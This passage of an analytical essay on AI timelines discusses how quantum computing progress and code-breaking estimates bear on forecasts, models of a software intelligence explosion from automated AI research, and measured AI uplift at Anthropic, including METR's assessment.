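AI may also reduce the need for quantum simulation. Aaronson points out that quantum computers will have to compete with classical methods, which now include deep learning systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, he says quantum computers might arrive but matter much less than people hoped in the 1990s, partly because of advances in classical AI.

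### The falling cost of breaking encryption

Most of the dramatic quantum news of 2025 and 2026 was about breaking encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves the problems behind the most widely used encryption methods exponentially faster than any known classical algorithm. Researchers have since tried to estimate how large a quantum computer would need to be to run it. They usually consider RSA-2048, the traditional test case, or 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, a newer method with shorter keys that protects Bitcoin, among other things.

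*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gave the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimated number of qubits by a factor of 20 in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. At the end of March 2026, Google published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, and a team from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic published a design that uses individual atoms as qubits, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues).

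| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | about a week |
| Google, 2026 | Elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve | 26,000 | about 10 days |

Gidney's improvement came partly from accepting a longer running time in exchange for fewer qubits. Running 20 million qubits for 8 hours uses 160 million qubit-hours, and running a million qubits for a week uses 168 million. The new method can still bring the date forward, because building a machine with a million good qubits is much easier than building one with 20 million.

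Cain and colleagues also gave up speed. Their fastest design would take about ten days to run a circuit like Google's, which has 70 million to 90 million of the most resource-intensive logic gates, so it would run only about 100 of these gates a second. Their smallest design, with 10,000 qubits, could take about three years. At 100 steps a second, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would need 32 years to catch up with a classical computer running 10^13 steps a second. The result could therefore bring code-breaking closer without making quantum computers any more useful for training AI. Google's design would be much faster, at roughly 70,000 gates a second if the calculation took 20 minutes, but a single 16-bit multiplication needs about 200 such gates by Hoefler and colleagues' count.

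The atomic design also depends on hardware that nobody has put together yet. Researchers have trapped about 6,100 atoms in one array without computing on them, and have carried out fault-tolerant operations on up to about 500 atoms. Cain and colleagues assume that one round of error checking takes a millisecond, but recent experiments took several milliseconds. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, says the smaller designs mostly combine things that leading laboratories have shown separately, while the faster ones rely on more speculative assumptions (Physics World, *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*).

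### Dating quantum computers

According to Cain and colleagues, better methods have reduced the number of qubits needed for code-breaking by five orders of magnitude in two decades, or about 1.8x a year on average. Forecasts that extrapolate only hardware will therefore tend to be too late. In 2020 Jaime Sevilla, who now directs Epoch AI, and the physicist Jess Riedel extrapolated the number and quality of qubits. They gave less than a 5% chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. Few experts would be so confident today. Aaronson wrote in *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms* that if hardware kept improving at its recent rate, he found it hard to see why useful fault-tolerant machines wouldn't exist within a decade. Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake about AI by expecting algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did.

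The hardware has surprised other experts too. Joe Altepeter manages a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that evaluates quantum computer designs. At the end of 2025 he said that someone would more likely than not build an industrially useful quantum computer, and that he had not expected to reach that conclusion so soon (Jacobs, *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025*).

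Forecasters who want to know whether AI experts are too conservative as well can check those experts' own record, which is much better evidence than quantum computing. Quantum computing is also a biased example, since people discuss it as a lesson in forecasting largely because it has recently moved fast. Reports of breakthroughs can be false, too. In March 2026, popular articles reported that a new algorithm could break RSA-2048 with only 5,000 physical qubits, and Aaronson dismissed it as "crap" on his blog.

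Public statements by individual experts are even harder to use. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that 15 years would be an early estimate for "very useful" quantum computers and 30 a late one, and that many people would believe 20. Shares in several quantum computing companies fell by more than a third in a day. In March he invited the heads of such companies to explain at Nvidia's annual conference why he had been wrong. By June he was saying that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and would be able to solve some interesting problems in the coming years.

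Huang could consistently believe both that quantum computers would solve some interesting problems within a few years and that very useful machines were twenty years away, though many people took his later remarks as a complete reversal. Those remarks gave no new date for the milestone he had originally described. Nvidia had a commercial interest in both messages, since it sells the AI chips that investors might compare with quantum computers, as well as software that connects those chips to quantum processors. Neither statement contained any information about how fast AI was improving.

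Aaronson's statements are more careful, but people have misread them too. In November 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. Cryptocurrency news sites quoted him in stories about threats to Bitcoin. When a reader asked whether he meant that encryption would be broken, he replied that factoring 15 into 3 × 5 would count, provided the machine was fully fault-tolerant. He thinks scaling up from there would be mostly predictable, but he did not say how long it would take.

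He had become more optimistic because several types of hardware had reached the accuracy that error correction requires. In December he said that the year's progress had made him take companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. His view of what quantum computers would be good for had hardly changed in 25 years. He still thought the main uses would be simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and breaking encryption.

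After the Google and Oratomic results, Aaronson guessed in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that they might bring code-breaking machines forward by "maybe a year?", though nobody knows when those machines would otherwise have arrived. He would not rule out one within three or four years. In reply to a reader, he said people should err toward early dates when preparing for code-breaking and toward late dates when expecting useful applications. The same expert may therefore sound optimistic or pessimistic depending on which mistake would be worse. When he gives an early date to warn people to replace old encryption, forecasters shouldn't treat it as his median estimate.

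### What AI contributed to the quantum results

The Oratomic result may be more informative about AI than about quantum computers. Dolev Bluvstein, one of its authors, told TIME there was "no question" that the team had used AI to speed up the work (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*). The team's key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse than the final versions. Another author, Robert Huang, then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with a test, and builds on the best ones.

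The AI tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way that Huang considered new. He thinks that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. The researchers then spent months checking the algorithm. John Preskill, a coauthor and a pioneer of the field, said people were still the main drivers of the research because they asked the right questions and guided the AI toward useful answers.

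These accounts come from the researchers themselves. The draft of their paper did not mention AI, whose role they planned to describe in a later paper. But other teams have reported similar gains. In October 2026 researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra described a system in which language models design fault-tolerant circuits and a classical simulator evaluates them. On eight tasks, the combined qubit and run-time requirements fell by factors of about 4 to more than 9,100 compared with known designs (Lupa.cz, *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*). For one decoding problem, the number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to under 2,400. Infleqtion, which builds atomic quantum computers, says that an operation discovered by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol roughly halved the number of two-qubit gates it needed for a demonstration (Lupa.cz, *Ještě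 přesnější kvantové hodiny, lepší kvantová Fourierova transformace, faktorizace čísla RSA‑896*).

AI has improved quickly at this kind of work. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that GPT-5, after several wrong attempts, had helped him with a proof about quantum complexity. He compared this to working with a graduate student, and thought GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper correctly (Willison, 2025). By spring 2026, Oratomic's researchers credited AI with rescuing a major result.

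Even so, these cases should not change a forecaster's timelines much. A computer can count the qubits and gates in a proposed circuit and check that it works, which gives the AI quick and reliable feedback. Forecasters already knew that AI was strong on problems with this kind of feedback. The largest gains may also be partly due to weak starting points, since researchers had put little effort into optimising some of the older circuits. And teams that tried the same approach and got nothing useful probably didn't announce it.

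Suppose Ruth gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive early. She thinks results like these had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI will arrive early, and an 80% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so her probability rises only to about 33%. The ratio would be larger if AI had chosen the research question itself, or if it had produced comparable gains in a field where checking an idea takes months. Gains in AI research would also matter more than gains in quantum research, because they could speed up AI progress.

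### Judging comment on other technologies

The quantum cases suggest five questions to ask about any expert who connects another technology to AI timelines.

- What exactly is the expert dating? Aaronson's live possibility included a machine that could only factor 15, and Huang first gave a date for "very useful" computers.
- Does the expert know about AI as well as the other technology? A physicist who can judge error rates in qubits may have no special knowledge of what limits AI training.
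- What does the expert stand to gain? Bluvstein co-founded Oratomic. Jeff Thompson, who told TIME that it is "very easy" to shrink the computer "if you just assume better qubits", runs a rival company. Both may be right, but an outside opinion would be more useful.
- How would the technology affect AI? Breaking encryption sooner doesn't make training cheaper. Aaronson accuses some quantum companies of selling investors and governments a story about revolutionising machine learning, and says that these are almost entirely different companies from the ones making technical progress.
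- Does the AI trend already include the effect? Past improvements in hardware and algorithms have already gone into the measured growth rates.

Optical chips, which calculate with light, are a good example because their connection to AI is direct. They can do the multiplications that make up most of AI training while using little energy. Suppose the founder of an optical chip company announces that multiplication will be ten times cheaper "within three years". A forecaster would first need to know whether the date refers to a laboratory demonstration or to chips that AI companies can buy in large numbers. The founder probably understands the device well, but has money at stake and may know less about the rest of a training run, such as moving data in and out of memory and converting signals between light and electricity.

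If multiplication makes up 70% of the cost of training and other costs stay the same, making multiplication ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of 2.7. Over the same three years, the performance per dollar of ordinary AI chips would improve 3.3x, at 1.49x a year. The optical chip would then be slightly worse value than the ordinary chips it had to replace, so the announcement should not change the forecast. If the whole training run became ten times cheaper, the gain beyond the trend would be a factor of three, or about five months of progress when effective compute grows 15x a year.

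## When automated research would speed itself up

AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that this feedback loop would lead to an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. But new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so the loop could just as well weaken. Most models of the loop hold hardware fixed, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can put better software to work almost at once.

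### The model and its condition

Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation. *A* is software quality, such as how much work an AI does per unit of compute, and *E* is research effort, measured in effective researchers. Apart from a constant,

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Lambda (λ) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Beta (β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

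While people do the research, steady growth requires more and more of them. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for speeding up as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort.

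The table assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ − β | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.39 | 12 days | 18 months |
| 0.2 | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 16 months | 91 months |

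The top row uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages that Chan and colleagues take from studies of three areas of AI. With these values, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half. However, a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is the opposite of crowding. If λ were 0.7 and *r* stayed the same, λ − β would be only about 0.2, and the tenfold speedup would take 32 months. Two forecasters who agree on *r* can therefore expect very different speeds.

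Taken literally, the second row implies infinite software quality after 35 months, but software can only get so efficient. Forethought, a research group, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching its limits. Ten doublings are only about three orders of magnitude, so these limits would probably not prevent the early part of an explosion.

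The table also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the last research tasks. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

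If that jump made progress five times faster from the start, ten doublings would take only 18 months even in the bottom row. For a milestone ten doublings away, the size of the jump may therefore matter more than whether λ exceeds β, which matters more for what happens after the milestone.

### Estimates of the return to research

If research effort grows steadily, the model implies that software quality eventually doubles *r* times each time effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data by dividing the logarithm of software quality's annual growth factor by the logarithm of research effort's. For example, if algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and the number of researchers grows 2.4x, which is close to recent staff growth at leading AI companies, then *r* is log 3 / log 2.4, or about 1.25.

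Most of the table comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares its own estimate with earlier ones. The earlier sources include *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, and a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
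| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Several fields | none given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone would produce ranges this wide. If the number of researchers again grew 2.4x a year, efficiency gains of 2x to 10x a year would imply an *r* between 0.8 and 2.6.

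Chan and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Compute grew rapidly in the same years, so when a calculation counts only people, gains that needed more chips are attributed to people alone, which makes *r* look too high for a world with fixed compute. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which makes *r* look too low. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting the people who published in a field, so they miss contributions from neighbouring fields.

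Estimates for AI research also mostly measure training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate relies mainly on inference, but his main source covers a few open models over a short period. Finally, economists have tested these growth models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion. A value slightly above 1 seems a reasonable central guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the feedback loop would fade.

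### Automating research task by task

The condition above assumes that AI does all the research. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) modelled the period before that. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

Davidson estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more research, so developers close this gap sooner. For example, a gap of 10,000x would take 3.4 years to close if effective compute grew 15x a year, and 1.7 years if that growth rate doubled on a logarithmic scale, to 225x a year. Davidson predicted that closing the gap would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within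 another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models gradual automation across the whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of which tasks AI can do and of investment and growth. Automation raises output, some of which pays for more computing power and research. *GATE* also makes it costly to change investment quickly, so extra money doesn't immediately become extra capacity.

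Partial automation helps much less than full automation because research tasks depend on one another. If AI writes code instantly but people still choose every experiment, choosing experiments soon takes up most of the time. How much less it helps depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and as σ rises, tasks can replace one another more easily.

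The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company whose AI can do 100 times as much work as its human researchers. It shows total research effort as a multiple of what the researchers could do alone. The last column uses σ = 0.61, the value in *GATE*.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.8x |
| 50% | 2x | 5.5x |
| 80% | 5x | 33x |
| 90% | 10x | 68x |
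| 100% | 101x | 101x |

If σ is 0, automating the last tenth of the tasks raises effort tenfold, as much as automating all the others. If σ is 0.61, automating 80% of the tasks already raises effort substantially, so the σ a forecaster assumes affects how early an acceleration could start. The table shows effort, and progress would rise by less because of crowding. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also finds that the gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

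Tadepalli uses this approach to derive two conditions that must both hold for an explosion. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them. The simpler model doesn't capture this distinction because it treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

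Each condition requires its own return to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over new tasks. He got the higher figure by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of human completion times in its task set. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he counted only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software.

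Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. His method assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, but METR has found that models do worse when a task requires judgement, so his estimate of the return for new tasks is probably too high.

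### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If cognitive labour and experiment compute are complements, extra labour helps less and less while compute stays fixed. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, under one common assumption, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

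That assumption corresponds to a σ of about 0.83 between labour and compute. If the two have equal weight, the largest possible speedup is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 4x when σ is 0.67, 32x at 0.83 and about 1,000x at 0.91. There is no limit once σ reaches 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

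The answer also depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

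Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that AI might improve these predictions. They add that some software improvements don't need large experiments. Researchers may also have found methods that need a lot of compute because they expected to have more of it every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other methods.

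More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, though this doesn't help if the next model needs proportionally larger experiments. Even a speedup capped at 30x would allow a year of software progress in 12 days. Compute therefore seems more likely to limit the size of an acceleration than to prevent one, unless σ is low or experiments have to keep growing.

### Dividing the work

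The standard model allows for crowding, but it still assumes that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

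AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish, and a million AI researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as a simulator that can test many designs together or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, limits effective effort.

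As a simple example, if the maximum useful number of AI researchers grows as *A*^φ, the condition for acceleration changes from λ > β to λφ > β. With a λ of 0.7, a β of 0.5 and this maximum limiting research from the start, research accelerates only if φ is above about 0.71.

- If φ is 1, the maximum keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, and ten doublings take 26 months as before.
- If φ is 0.8, growth still accelerates, but ten doublings take 38 months.
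- If φ is about 0.71, growth is steady, and they take 45 months.

Past research teams were small enough for this limit to matter little, so a historical *r* above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their code and records immediately, so the maximum may jump when they replace people. They can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. However, copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

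Nobody has measured how strong the limit is for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

### Training time

Each trip around the feedback loop also takes time, because developers must build an improved AI before it can help with the next one. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one trip the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

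Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after two years and AI researchers run on them. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. In this model, computers reach infinite speed after four years, but only because the time per doubling shrinks toward zero. If every doubling takes at least, say, one month, only a finite number can happen in any finite period.

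A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. If each generation takes three months and four successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, software quality would be 1,024 times higher after a year. Ord shows that growth can continue to be faster than any exponential in this way without ever becoming infinite. Training time is therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity but a weaker one against years of progress in a few months.

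Developers can also shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pre-training instead of starting again. Forethought points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so developers might keep making them shorter. However, if a developer uses a fourfold efficiency gain to cut training time to a quarter, the resulting model is no better. It is unclear how much either method can shorten the wait, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

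### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

People still do much of the work in AI research, so the full-automation model doesn't describe today's feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the current loop could sustain an acceleration with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies the effects around the loop:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

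They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year. One unit of algorithmic progress is an efficiency gain of *e* (about 2.7x), which they estimate adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Automated research would therefore speed itself up if each ECI point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, they use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that engineers got no clear benefit from the first model and the 4x gain reported in Anthropic's staff survey from the second. That is 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

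The 4x figure is probably much too high. Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x would give less than 3% per point. A gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the rise in total research effort, which depends on compute as well as labour. The threshold is uncertain too, and the table shows how it changes with the rate of algorithmic progress if research inputs still grow 3x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
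| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 10x a year for all stages of development. If that figure and the 4x survey answer were both right, the loop would already be strong enough. With Greenblatt's guess, it would fall short at every rate in the table, so the loop is most likely not strong enough yet. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

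An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the return to research is 1, effort has to double for every 4.5 ECI points, or about every three and a half months at 15 points a year. The gain reported in Anthropic's surveys had a doubling time of about four months. Even allowing for the surveys' weaknesses, the loop may be much stronger now than the average implies.

Revenue from better AI also strengthens the loop by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly, but it could produce an acceleration even if the software loop alone did not.

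An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by a factor of only 1.98, and further progress depends on the process that AI has not improved. Some improvements have a limit. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow abilities, such as optimising programs whose results are easy to check. AI could then improve its own training quickly without becoming much better at work that requires judgement. That would bring an automated coder closer but might speed up the arrival of AGI much less, unless the narrow systems discovered a more general method, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

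## How much AI is speeding up research so far

Figures published in 2026 for how much AI helps technical staff range from 4% to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output. A team's output also depends on how work passes from one person to the next. Timeline forecasts need a third quantity, AI-attributable acceleration, which is the factor by which using AI in research speeds up overall AI progress.

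Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. A week's work now takes her 64% of a week, so she works about 1.6x as fast. A senior colleague has to approve every change and can review only 30% more than before, so the team's output rises to 1.3x its previous level. If progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and the company has no more chips than before, progress speeds up by the square root of 1.3, or about 1.14x. Someone could honestly report the speedup from AI as 10x, 1.6x, 1.3x or 1.14x.

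### Trials and staff polls

The most careful measurement of the speedup from AI is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers took about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers had a larger speedup, about 1.2x. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but says the experiment can no longer show by how much, because the developers and tasks missing from it may be the ones that AI helps most. METR is redesigning the study.

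Staff at AI companies report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with an older model, and 4x in the March survey.

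Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them, which is another good reason for caution. The polls are more useful for judging whether uplift is rising or falling. It has probably risen since March, unless staff have become much more prone to exaggerate.

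### Counting code

Anthropic also has data that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

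METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a large uplift, though others at METR disagree. He finds that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone give an uplift of more than 2x in every standard economic model he tried.

A simple model shows where the disagreement could lie. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of her time she spent on code before AI. If she produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, her uplift is 8^*s*.

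| Share of time on code before AI | Uplift if all 8x is useful | Uplift if only 4x is useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 33% | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.0x |

The assumption about quality therefore matters a lot. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. AI code can also be longer than necessary.

Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The company would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it did not gain four years of valuable work.

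### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far on the pace of progress inside a leading AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. The data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount.

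A marked acceleration would have surprised METR before it saw the data. Research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing compute, so progress would probably speed up only if some other input grew remarkably fast. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

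Press reports give several ranges for this estimate because METR published more than one. The benchmark figures use AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9x | 1.5x–2.8x (95% interval) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | no single figure | 1.1x–2.9x |
| AECI growth with all developers' models included | 1.4x | none given |
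| METR's overall judgement | about 2x | 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval accounts for statistical error but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong method. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method. The overall judgement also draws on interviews and other internal evidence.

The 1.4x figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x probably overstates how much Anthropic has sped up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a comparison with its own past more informative.

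METR lists other reasons it could be wrong. AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical usefulness.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

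A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as buying more chips, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

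A better training method is the most obvious of those other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. But reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, well inside METR's comparison period. They can explain a further speedup after October 2025 only if the method used to train them kept getting more productive.

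If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1x to 2x, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2x the old rate without the additional help, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7x. We can use the table to check whether this is compatible with the reported uplift. It assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight and that only labour becomes more productive. As before, σ measures how easily extra labour can make up for limited compute.

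| Uplift across the research staff | Acceleration if σ = 1 | Acceleration if σ = 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess for April) | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x (March survey) | 2.0x | 1.8x |
| 12x (October polls) | 3.5x | 2.4x |

An acceleration of 1.7x would require an uplift of about 3x under either assumption. That is more than Ryan Greenblatt thought likely in the spring, but a quarter of the 12x that staff reported in October. METR's estimate and the staff polls can both be roughly right only if much of each person's gain is lost to reviews, waiting for chips, or work that adds little to the next model. An uplift of 3x seems more believable than 12x, but the 3x figure depends on METR's 80%, which is a guess.

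Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

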